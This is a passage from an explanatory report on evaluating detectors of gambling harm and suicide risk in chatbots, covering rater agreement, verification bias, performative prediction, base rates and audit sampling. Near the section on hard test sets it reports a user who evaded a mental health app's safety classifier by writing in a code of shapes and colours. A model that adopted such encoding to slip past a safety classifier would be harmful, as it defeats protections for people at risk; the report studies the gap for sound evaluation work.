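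Smith and colleagues wanted to improve on the labels in eRisk, a series of shared tests on Reddit posts. They report that the first two gambling tasks counted people as cases if they had posted in a forum about problem gambling, a looser standard than requiring them to declare a problem. One entry based on BERT found 98% of those cases, but its precision was only 16%. The researchers suggest that loose labels may be part of the reason, because people without a gambling problem also post in such forums.

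### How much raters agree

A benchmark whose labels depend on human judgement should report how often two raters agree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not what state the users were in.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Suppose two clinicians rate the same 1,000 replies, each calls 200 undesirable, and they give the same rating to 770.

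| | B: undesirable | B: desirable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: undesirable | 85 | 115 | 200 |
| A: desirable | 115 | 685 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If both had handed out their 200 "undesirable" ratings at random, they would still have agreed on about 680 replies, 40 of them undesirable and 640 desirable. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

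kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.77 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.28. Random rating gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

Kappa depends heavily on the share of replies that the clinicians considered undesirable, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. The next table shows the results for two possible shares, assuming that both clinicians use the label equally often.

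| Share called undesirable | Agreement | Kappa | Chance that B confirms A's "undesirable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 0.42 | 71% |
| Half | 77% | 0.54 | 77% |
| A fifth | 71% | 0.09 | 28% |
| A fifth | 77% | 0.28 | 43% |

If the clinicians rated only a fifth of the replies undesirable, a second clinician would have disagreed with most of those ratings. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". On a widely used scale, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. With 74% agreement, a kappa in that range would imply that the clinicians rated roughly a fifth to a third of the replies undesirable. But OpenAI may have meant "fair" in its everyday sense.

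Kappa also depends on which examples the benchmark includes. Suppose its designers add 1,000 easy replies to the set above, 500 obviously terrible and 500 obviously fine, and the clinicians agree on all of them. Overall agreement rises to 88.5% and kappa from 0.28 to 0.75, although the clinicians still disagree as often about the difficult replies. Designers should therefore publish the full table of ratings, separately for hard and easy cases if they can.

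Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. Two raters told to ignore questions about pets will agree that Dana's last message is harmless.

### Chatbot benchmarks with clinicians' labels

Several recent benchmarks use clinicians, but they differ in what the clinicians rate. In 2025, McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 hypothetical questions about suicide on a five-level scale. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times to see whether the chatbots became less willing to answer as the risk rose. Each label applies to a question, so a request for national suicide statistics has the same low rating whether a student or a person in crisis sends it.

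*CounselBench*, also from 2025, used real questions that people had posted on a public counselling website. A hundred mental health professionals produced 2,000 ratings of the answers, which were written by language models and human therapists, but did not rate the questions themselves.

VERA-MH, an open-source chatbot test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses language models to play users in distress. In a 2026 study, Bentley and colleagues had licensed clinicians rate the conversations for safe and unsafe behaviour by the chatbot. The clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, well above any of the values calculated for OpenAI's clinicians. But the two groups rated different conversations with different instructions, so the gap may have little to do with the clinicians.

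All three test how chatbots reply. The closest study of whether clinicians agree about the *writer* is older and used social media. In 2018, Shing and colleagues asked experts to read the posts of 245 Reddit users who had written in a forum for suicidal people, and to place each user in one of four risk levels. The experts' agreement was about 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, compared with about 0.55 for crowdworkers who did the same task on a larger group. So trained people can reach similar conclusions about how much risk a set of posts expresses. The study didn't track what happened to the users afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether those conclusions were right.

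The designer of a set of simulated users knows which of them are in danger, but also decides how much each character reveals. Suppose a benchmark has 100 suicidal characters, and 90 of them mention death within three messages because that is how the language model playing them portrays suicidal people. A keyword search for mentions of death would have a sensitivity of 90%. If the designer made the characters more guarded, the same search might find 20 of them. A company couldn't use either figure to estimate how many real users in danger the search would find, because nobody has measured how often such users mention death.

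Clinicians can rate how realistic the characters seem, as Bentley and colleagues asked them to do. This would catch characters who talk like a textbook, but it is less useful for judging portrayals of people who don't tell a chatbot or a clinician that they are suicidal, because clinicians have little experience of what such people write.

Simulation is better suited to testing how a detector responds to a controlled change. A designer could write two versions of Dana's conversation that differ only in whether she mentions her own job loss, then check whether the detector's score changes. The result would be informative even if no real user ever wrote either version.

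### When a language model does the rating

Clinicians are expensive, and a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't ask them to reread thousands of conversations each time. Many benchmarks therefore have a language model apply the labeling instructions instead. OpenAI reported the effect of its October 2025 update using both clinicians' ratings and automated grading, and also estimated the effect on live conversations. The automated column in this table shows the fall in replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines, converted from the scores it reported.

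| Topic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Fall on the automated test | Estimated fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% | about 80% |

The automated test shows the larger improvement on every topic, but this doesn't prove that the grader was too generous. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the other two columns compare it with the previous version of GPT-5. The conversations may have differed too. Readers could compare the grader with the clinicians only if OpenAI published both sets of ratings for the same replies.

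Bentley and colleagues' automated judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 that the clinicians reached with one another. This is encouraging, although a consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings because individual quirks tend to cancel out. The automated judges in *CounselBench* did worse, rating models' answers too highly and overlooking safety problems that the professionals had noticed. The difference may come from the instructions, since a judge with a detailed list of safe and unsafe behaviours has less to decide than one that must assess the general quality of advice. A good result on one benchmark therefore doesn't justify using an automated judge on another.

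A language model used as a rater can make the labels look more reliable than they are. If it gives a conversation the same rating every time, its agreement with itself is perfect even if the rating is wrong. Averaging five clinicians' ratings reduces their individual errors, but any error shared by five runs of one model remains after averaging.

The risk is greater when the detector and the automated rater are similar models, because both may label Dana's question about the dog harmless, and the benchmark will then score the detector as correct. One precaution is to have clinicians label a random sample of conversations, including ones the automated rater labeled harmless, because they would miss Dana's if they checked only those it labeled risky.

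### Predicting suicide and recognizing what someone has written

Clinicians are poor at predicting suicidal behaviour, even when they interview the person. In 2019, Woodford and colleagues combined eight studies, with 22,499 patients, in which clinicians used their own judgement to classify patients as at high or low risk of future self-harm. The clinicians classified as high-risk only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves. Of all the patients they classified as high-risk, 22% went on to harm themselves.

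Predicting deaths is harder because they are rarer. In 2016, Large and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of psychiatric patients, which didn't rely only on clinicians' unaided judgement to assess risk. About 5.5% of the patients in the high-risk groups died by suicide during the follow-up, compared with 1% of the others. The high-risk label was therefore informative, but 44% of the suicides were among patients who didn't have it.

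These figures may understate the clinicians' skill. A patient whom a doctor considers high-risk may receive more care, and if the care works, the doctor's correct warning will count as a false alarm. Still, the clinicians in these studies could question patients and often read their medical records. A rater reading a chatbot transcript has much less information, so the rater's forecasts are unlikely to be better.

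Defenders of clinician-labelled benchmarks can argue that raters don't need to predict what a user will do to label expressed risk, since they can identify an explicit wish to die from the message alone. Detecting such messages is also useful, because a company has good reason to show the user a helpline right away.

That answer works less well for implicit signs. A rater who counts a question about rehoming an old dog as a sign of suicidal thoughts assumes that people who plan to die sometimes find new homes for their pets. This assumption is only useful if people in danger ask the question more often than other people do. The list of implicit signs in a rater's instructions is therefore partly a set of predictions, and a benchmark that includes them should report results for explicit and implicit cases separately.

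What the company does with a flag also matters. If it shows Dana a helpline she doesn't need, she loses a few seconds. If it alerts a friend, as ChatGPT can do for users who have named a trusted contact, a mistake could embarrass her or make her hide her feelings next time. The alert is justified only if there is a fair chance that she is in danger, and a detector's score for recognizing suicidal language doesn't measure that chance.

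## Handling labels that the platform's own actions create

When a detector flags someone, the gambling company may phone the customer, or the chatbot may show a helpline number. Researchers often take their labels from records of what happened next, but the company's response affects what those records contain. Staff learn a lot about the people the detector flagged and very little about anyone else. If the help works, the harm that would have shown the detector was right never happens.

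### When staff check mainly the flagged users

Suppose a detector flags 200 of an operator's 10,000 customers. Staff investigate all 200. They also review 50 unflagged customers, but only because those 50 had complained.

| | Cases found | Non-cases found | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 40 | 9,750 |

Suppose staff know of 110 cases, and the detector flagged 100 of them, so its sensitivity looks like 91%. Staff then check 490 unflagged customers chosen at random and find 5 cases. That is about 1%, which implies roughly 100 cases among all 9,800 unflagged customers. The detector therefore found 100 cases and missed about 100, so its sensitivity is about 50%.

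Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

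*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the bias also makes specificity look too low. The operator would calculate a specificity of 29% (40 of 140) from the table, although the detector left about 99% of all non-cases unflagged. The precision of 50% is correct because staff checked everyone the detector flagged.

A standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, takes the share of cases among the checked people with each test result and applies it to everyone with that result. With the random check, this gives the 50% sensitivity. With the 50 complainers, 20% of whom were cases, it implies 1,960 missed cases and a sensitivity of about 5%. The correction works only if the checked people resemble those who weren't checked. The simulation study found it inadequate when there are few false negatives, and the random check found only five, so the 50% is a rough estimate.

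Staff may also use a weaker check for unflagged people. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no later signs of a clot. An operator might treat unflagged customers as non-cases if they don't self-exclude within a year, which would make Ben a non-case.

Computer scientists study the same difficulty under the name "selective labels". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart problems, connects it to verification bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses the common example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would be re-arrested before trial only if it releases him. A model trained on such records predicts something narrower than its developers intended. According to *Learning under selective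 labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it learns whether a person is a case given that a human already expects it, rather than whether a person is likely to be a case.

Statistical corrections are harder when staff know things that aren't in the data, such as how a customer sounded on the phone. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), researchers can then often estimate only a range. To get a single figure, they have to assume that people with the same recorded data are equally likely to be cases whether or not staff checked them, and that everyone had some chance of being checked. Without the random check in the example, anywhere from none to all of the 9,750 unchecked customers could be cases, so the detector's sensitivity could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

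### When help changes the outcome

Now suppose the label is self-exclusion in the following month, and 100 of the 200 flagged customers would self-exclude if the operator did nothing. The operator sends all 200 a message, and 40 of the 100 cut back and no longer feel the need to self-exclude. The other 60 self-exclude, so the detector's measured precision falls from 50% to 30%. If the message had helped all 100 in this way, measured precision would have fallen to zero.

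If the operator retrains its detector on these records, the new version will learn that customers like the 40 don't self-exclude, and may stop flagging them. Those customers would then no longer get the message that helped the 40. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a model's predictions change the data that developers later use to retrain it.

Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects its own outcome. The idea is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Three later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle account for this reaction and publish a forecast that comes true.

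Suppose a gambling operator offers more help to customers with higher predicted risk, so that a customer with a predicted risk of *p* has an actual risk of 0.5 − 0.4*p*. A prediction of 50% leads to an actual risk of 30%, while a prediction of about 36% leads to an actual risk of about 36%. The second prediction is accurate, but the operator needs to know that the customer's risk without help is 50%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on performative prediction, much of which seeks models that perform well on the data they influence. A harm detector trained that way could give a low score to someone who is safe only because staff keep phoning him.

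An intervention can also create the label. Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, studied calls that Sweden's Svenska Spel made to customers with risky gambling habits. In the four weeks after the calls, 11% of the 1,420 people it reached self-excluded and 10% set a limit, compared with 8% and 5% of the 1,504 it couldn't reach. The operator didn't choose at random whom to reach, and people who answer the phone may be more ready to change, so the calls may not have caused the whole difference. If they did, calling 1,000 flagged customers would raise the number of self-exclusions from 80 to 110, and the detector's measured precision from 8% to 11%, with no change to the detector.

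A successful intervention can lower measured precision by making self-exclusion unnecessary, or raise it by persuading people to self-exclude. Interventions can also affect labels based on spending. Delfabbro and colleagues list a study in which players who received personalised messages reduced their expected losses and playing time more than matched players who didn't.

### Cases that gambling operators identified

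Two public datasets from bwin, covering 4,056 and 4,132 customers, use labels from the company's responsible-gambling programme. In *Detection of Problem Gambling with Less Features Using Machine Learning Methods*, Jiao, Wong-Padoongpatt and Yang (2024) trained a neural network on both, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.90. With only five betting measures from each dataset, the AUCs barely fell, to 0.74 and 0.88.

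These scores measure how well the network predicts who ended up in the programme. The paper lists the reasons for the flags, with a range for each.

| Reason for the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| Closed or reopened an account because of problem gambling | 40–45% |
| Requested a limit change | 15–22% |
| Reported a problem | 14–16% |
| Asked to block some games because of problem gambling | 13–15% |
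| Requested a higher personal deposit limit | 4–5% |
| Complained heavily about fair play | 2% |
| Other reasons, including being under age | 0–1% each |

Nearly all of these flags began with something the customer asked for or told the company. A customer who never contacted bwin would usually count as a non-case, however severe his gambling problem was. People who bet every day also have more occasions to contact the company, which may partly explain why the number of betting days predicted the flags so well.

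PwC tried to avoid using self-exclusion as a proxy for problem gambling by seeking cases that operators had investigated more thoroughly. In earlier interviews, it had found that operators confirmed suspected harm mainly by hand, for example by having a trained call-centre expert talk to the customer or by looking at the customer's Facebook and LinkedIn pages. For its 2017 report, PwC asked the four operators in its survey for 13 months of data on about 1,000 customers, including at least 60 whom the operator had verified as problem gamblers. Only one supplied such a dataset. Another could offer only customers who had self-excluded.

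Even the one usable dataset fell short of the request. Of its 984 customers, 50 had self-excluded, and the operator had excluded only 36 after an investigation. PwC then applied the model it had trained on PGSI scores to this dataset. At the middle threshold, the model flagged 69% of the customers the operator had excluded and 54% of the self-excluders, compared with about 48% of the problem gamblers in the survey.

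PwC was encouraged by this, but verified cases may be easier to detect. The staff presumably noticed customers who bet heavily, and the model flags heavy betting. About 92% of the excluded customers belonged to PwC's four heavy-betting groups, compared with 78% of the problem gamblers in the survey. Few people like Grace, who splits her betting between sites, would appear on a list made this way.

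The model flagged 25 of the 36 customers the operator had excluded, but also about 12% of the 898 active customers, or roughly 108 people, so about 19% of the customers it flagged were verified cases. PwC reports a precision of 49%, but only after rescaling the data to match the higher share of cases in its earlier sample. PwC suggests that the model may be too sensitive, or that some of the flagged active customers may be problem gamblers whom the operator had missed. Nobody had checked the 108, so PwC couldn't tell which explanation was right. It recommended another test with cases identified independently of the operators.

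### What chatbot companies do after a flag

Chatbot companies respond to flags in several ways, and each affects the labels differently. The mildest is a helpline banner, such as the one in Claude. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after a user sees it.

That pause would mislead a researcher who used banners as a record of what the detector flagged. If Dana's remark about next month triggered the banner, her question about the dog 20 minutes later wouldn't trigger another, even if the detector flagged it too. Anthropic also doesn't send conversations or account details to the helplines. This protects users' privacy, but the helplines can't report which flagged users called, so the company gets no outcome label from them.

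A second response is to switch models. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that OpenAI had begun using reasoning models for some conversations that showed signs of acute distress. The company said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. The rest of the conversation then depends partly on the flag. The user might write something calmer because the new model answered well, and a rater who read the whole transcript might decide that the flag was a false alarm.

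Trusted Contact adds human review, but according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers receive a conversation only after the automated system has flagged it and ChatGPT has notified the user. Reviewers can therefore reject false alarms but won't see people the detector missed. The notice may also change what the user writes next. For example, someone who learns that ChatGPT might alert his sister may say he was joking even if he wasn't.

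Only people who set up the feature can produce these labels. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting it up may be hard for someone in a crisis. The reviewed cases will therefore over-represent people who planned ahead and had somebody to name.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a separate review process for possible violence. Trained staff assess flagged accounts and can ban the user, escalate the case or dismiss it, and the company notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. A benchmark shouldn't treat these decisions as ground truth. Reviewers can "deprioritize" a case as low risk without establishing that the user is harmless, and a ban prevents OpenAI from seeing what the user would have written next. Appeals from banned users may reveal some false alarms, but they don't reveal cases that were never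 flagged.

Some missed cases reach companies by other routes. Anthropic, for example, has procedures for concerns raised by user reports or third parties. Like the 50 complainers in the gambling example, these cases show that the detector misses people, but not how many.

The mental health app Koko asked flagged users whether they were in crisis. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports on 1,580 people whose posts Koko's system had classified as showing a crisis. (Morris co-founded Koko.) Trained coders had agreed with about 90% of the system's flags in a separate sample of posts. But only 66% of the flagged users agreed that they were in crisis. Of the rest, about half said the system was wrong, and half said they had written about someone else.

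Their denials may not be reliable either. Of the users who called the flag a mistake and answered Koko's follow-up some hours later, 41% said they had used a crisis service. Koko put these questions only to flagged users, not to the 27,724 people whose posts it had not flagged, so the answers provide no information about missed cases.

### Ways to get cleaner labels

The direct remedy for verification bias is to audit a random sample of unflagged users, examining them as carefully as the flagged ones. Chatbot companies would then have to read private conversations that no system had flagged. OpenAI couldn't send these to the Trusted Contact reviewers without breaking its promise to tell users first, so it would need volunteers or a separate form of consent. An audit doesn't show whether flagged users would have come to harm without help, because they have still received it.

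Recording the label before anyone intervenes solves this problem, at least for labels of a person's present state. An operator could have staff assess flagged customers before sending them a message, and a rater could read Dana's conversation only up to the first banner. Koko similarly asked flagged users about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts, then stopped and showed crisis resources as soon as an answer indicated high risk. This delayed help by a few questions at most. However, labels recorded this early can't show whether a forecast about next month would have come true without help.

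A company can test forecasts by launching an intervention in stages. Suppose the operator randomly divides its 200 flagged customers into two groups of 100 and sends one group the message in June and the other in July. If 30 people in the first group and 50 in the second self-exclude during June, the detector's precision without the message is 50%, based on the waiting group, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the estimated effect of the message. Svenska Spel's comparison of people it reached with people it couldn't reach is weaker because the groups weren't randomly assigned and may have differed from the start.

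If the company has already launched the intervention for everyone at or above a risk threshold, it can estimate the effect by comparing customers just below the threshold with those just above it. Suppose it sends the message to every customer who scores at least 0.80. Customers who score 0.79 are almost as risky as those who score 0.80, but they don't get the message. If 50 of 400 customers just below the threshold self-exclude and only 30 of 400 just above it do, the message prevents about 40% of self-exclusions near the threshold. If it worked equally well for all 200 flagged customers in the earlier example, the 60 observed self-exclusions would imply 100 without the message. But the company can't tell from this comparison whether it works equally well for all of them, because a customer who scores 0.98 may react quite differently from one who scores 0.80.

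Both comparisons require an outcome that the company can observe for every user. A gambling operator can use self-exclusion, despite its faults, while a chatbot company usually has only the user's later conversations. If a flagged user stops writing, they may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

### Why suicidal users can't go without help

Withholding an intervention from a random group is the most reliable way to learn what happens without it, but doing this to users flagged as suicidal would be unacceptable. The company would be deliberately keeping a helpline number from people it had reason to believe were in danger, although showing it takes almost no effort. Some might die as a result, and they wouldn't have agreed to the risk.

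Such a trial would also need hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose that, without help, one in 1,000 flagged users would die by suicide during the study, and that help would prevent a quarter of these deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 220,000 flagged users in each group. The group without help would suffer about 55 deaths that help would have prevented.

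The Koko trial instead showed everyone it flagged a list of crisis services and randomised an addition to it. The treatment group was also asked whether they would use the list, and those who were reluctant could read short replies to common fears, such as the belief that calling a helpline always brings the police. Among the 41% of participants who answered the follow-up, those in the treatment group were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar addition on the website of the Dutch suicide helpline, where fewer than 10% of people who take a self-test for suicidal thoughts go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

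OpenAI could have introduced Trusted Contact in a similar way, by offering it to randomly chosen users first while everyone continued to see helplines. OpenAI launched the feature gradually in May 2026 but didn't mention a comparison in its announcement. Trials like these can measure how much an extra form of help adds, but not how many flagged users would have come to harm with no help at all, so a benchmark for suicide risk has to rely on labels recorded before the help arrives.

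Gambling operators have somewhat more freedom, since delaying a message about deposit limits by a month is usually less dangerous. But British rules require automated action when indicators of harm are strong, so an operator there couldn't leave its highest-risk customers alone for a test. It could instead randomly assign them to either a phone call or an imposed limit and compare the results.

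## Building a test set when true cases are rare

Even a perfectly labelled test set can overstate a detector's precision if cases are much more common in it than among real users. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on the base rate, so the same detector can work well on a gambling site but send a chatbot company's reviewers mostly false alarms if cases are rarer there.

### How the base rate sets precision

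Suppose a chatbot company has 100,000 users, of whom 150 are cases. This is the 0.15% in OpenAI's weekly estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 135 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people. Its precision is therefore 135 out of 1,134, or 12%. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

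When cases are rare, precision depends mostly on how often the detector flags people who are fine. Finding all 150 cases would raise precision only to 13%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 100 and raise precision to 57%.

The next table compares this base rate with one of 6%, roughly the share of problem gamblers among the active customers who answered PwC's survey. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

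| Specificity | Precision if 0.15% are cases | Precision if 6% are cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 36% |
| 99% | 12% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 57% | 98% |

A gambling operator might accept a specificity of 90%, since more than a third of the customers it contacted would be problem gamblers. At the same specificity, the chatbot company would have 74 false alarms for every true case.

### Test sets that leave out the middle

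PwC's model for GambleAware shows how a test set can make a detector look more precise than it is. To get a clearer signal, PwC dropped the 6,013 respondents who scored from 1 to 7 on the PGSI. This raised the share of cases from about 6% to 14.6%. The model then flagged the 20% of remaining people with the highest risk scores, with a sensitivity of 73.3% and a precision of 53.5%. Those figures imply roughly the following counts.

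| | PGSI 8 or more | PGSI 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 495 | 430 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 3,517 | 3,697 |
| Total | 675 | 3,947 | 4,622 |

The specificity is about 89%, because the model flagged 11% of the people who scored 0. If it also flagged 11% of the people PwC had dropped, it would raise about 655 more false alarms and its precision would fall to 31%.

The true figure is probably lower still. PwC found that people in the middle bands had risk scores between those of the two extremes, so the model probably flags more than 11% of them. PwC doesn't report the rate, but if it were 20%, precision would be 23% and specificity 84%.

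This is spectrum bias, the error that arises when a test set holds only clear cases and clear non-cases. The formula above can correct for a different base rate but not for spectrum bias, which changes the sensitivity and specificity that go into the formula. Correcting for it requires running the detector on the borderline cases that the test set left out.

The same problem affects a more impressive figure in the report, a precision of 74.8% among customers in the four heavy-betting groups. Problem gamblers made up 33.5% of the people in that comparison, but only 12.6% of the customers in those groups (424 of 3,374) when the middle scorers are included. At that lower share, precision would fall to about 46%, even if the model flagged middle scorers no more often than people who scored 0. PwC acknowledges that its precision figures are probably inflated because its samples over-represent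 problem gamblers.

Leaving out people with intermediate PGSI scores is a reasonable way to train a model, but the test set should include them, and the benchmark should report the share of people flagged in each PGSI band. An operator may find a flag on someone who scores 7 useful, even if it counts as a false alarm, but has less reason to want one on someone who scores 0.

Chatbot tests can also have few borderline cases. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis detector made by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them. Language models wrote the main test set, which had 900 crisis messages and 900 routine health messages on topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results. Most of the crisis messages (91%) stated the risk outright. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which messages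 were crises (kappa 0.99), so there can't have been many borderline ones.

The detector's sensitivity was 99.0% and its specificity 99.2%. On a second set of 794 messages related to mental health, sensitivity barely changed, but specificity fell to 85.9%, probably because the harmless messages in that set were closer in subject to the dangerous ones. An insurance query is easy to tell from a suicidal message, but a detector in use must also handle messages from novelists, bereaved parents and nursing students with questions about overdoses.

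Nelson and colleagues project a precision of 72% if 2% of messages are crises. With the sensitivity and specificity from the second set, precision would be 12% at that base rate and 1% at a base rate of 0.15%. They conclude that people need to review the detector's alerts.

Their main test set is also too small to estimate precision closely when true cases are rare. The detector raised seven false alarms on 900 harmless messages, so its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 98.4% to 99.6%. At a base rate of 0.15%, precision would then be between 9% and 27%. A company that wants to show a specificity of 99.9% needs to test many thousands of harmless conversations, because a detector that specific would raise only about one false alarm in 900.

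### Test sets made of hard cases

Designers can also do the opposite and fill a test with difficult conversations. OpenAI chose adversarial conversations for its mental health tests, to provoke bad replies, and states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A detector that misses 40% of the cases in such a set might miss only 5% of the cases among real users, or it might do badly there too, so designers can't infer its performance among real users from the hard set alone.

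Hard test sets are useful because easy ones stop distinguishing between systems. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated four published safety tests on Ash, a mental health chatbot, and six general-purpose models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests. A harder set leaves room to measure improvement, shows developers which kinds of conversation their systems handle badly, and lets them check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault.

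The way designers choose hard cases can decide which system scores higher. Suppose two detectors each miss a random 10% of true cases, independently of each other. A developer collects 100 cases that the first detector missed and tests both detectors on them. The first scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. In the same way, a company that builds its test from the old version's failures will exaggerate how much the new version has improved. Designers can reduce this problem by using failures from several unrelated systems, or by having clinicians pick the hard cases without seeing any system's output.

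A hard test set also needs hard non-cases, such as a history student's questions about suicide in ancient Rome. Without them, a detector that flags every mention of death would score very well. Putting the specificity measured on these non-cases into the precision formula would make the estimate too low, because most real non-cases are much easier.

Real users also write things that designers wouldn't think of. One Ash user worked out a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm scars and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier wasn't triggered.

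### Four ways to choose the sample

A simple random sample of users has the right base rate and the right mix of easy and hard conversations, but it must be very large to include enough true cases. Finding 100 cases at a base rate of 0.15% means reviewing about 67,000 users, compared with about 1,700 at 6%. Even 100 cases give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the detector finds 90 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 82% to 95%.

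Searching for keywords takes much less work. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from ten words and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, yet it found only a third of the toxic comments. A benchmark that took all its cases from such a filter would leave out the other two-thirds, and the filter would score a sensitivity of 100% on it. A search for "kill myself" would likewise find explicit statements but miss Dana's question about her dog.

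Another shortcut is to review only the people a detector scores highest. This yields plenty of cases, but testing the same detector on this sample introduces verification bias, because nobody checked for cases among the people it scored low. Choosing the sample with a different detector helps only if the two detectors miss different cases.

Stratified sampling keeps much of the saving without the bias. The designer uses a detector's scores to divide all users into groups, or strata, then draws a random sample from every one, including the lowest-scoring. Each sampled person represents a known number of others. Here is an invented example with a million users and 1,500 cases.

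| Score | Users | True cases | Users reviewed | Cases found | Each stands for | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 48,000 | 400 | 4,800 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Low | 950,000 | 100 | 9,500 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 14,800 | 291 | | 1,500 |

Reviewers find 291 cases among 14,800 users. A simple random sample of the same size would contain about 22.

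Estimates from the sample can be misleading without the weights. Suppose a detector finds every case in the high stratum and none elsewhere. It finds 250 of the 291 cases in the sample, an unweighted sensitivity of 86%. With the weights, it finds 1,000 of 1,500, or 67%. If a benchmark publishes its conversations without their weights, people will probably report the unweighted figure.

The estimate of 100 cases in the low stratum is the least reliable because it depends on the one case reviewers found there. By chance, they could easily have found none or three, which would have changed the estimate to 0 or 300.

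In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best stratified designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst did no better. A poor detector makes the strata less useful but doesn't bias the result, as long as people supply the labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that taking 60 items from each of ten strata cut the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

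Pinterest uses a related method every day to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of being sampled is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and a small constant ensures that even the lowest-scoring items have some chance. For three types of violation, this produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

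Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power before using them to draw the sample. Violations then made up a fifth of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores. An item that scored 0.1 was about 6,600 times less likely to enter the sample than an item with the same number of views that scored 0.9. It therefore had to count about 6,600 times as much when it was drawn, and a few such items dominated the estimate.

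### How large an audit has to be

A company already running a detector can check every flagged user and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the detector flags 2,500 of a million users, and reviewers confirm 1,350 as cases. They then check 5,000 of the 997,500 unflagged users and find no cases. The detector could still have missed hundreds of cases, because even 200 among the unflagged users would put only about one in the sample on average.

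In fact, the detector could be missing about 600 people. If 0.06% of unflagged users were cases, a random sample of 5,000 would contain none about 5% of the time, so 0.06% is the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence. The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating this limit: when a random sample of *n* people contains no cases, the limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. Since 0.06% of the 997,500 unflagged users is about 600, the detector may have found only 1,350 of 1,950 cases, a sensitivity of 69%.

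| Unflagged users checked, with no cases found | Cases possibly missed | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,990 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 600 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 150 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 60 | 96% |

If the detector had missed 150 people, an audit of 5,000 would find none of them nearly half the time. An audit of that size therefore can't establish that a detector is good, although it can reveal a very bad one.

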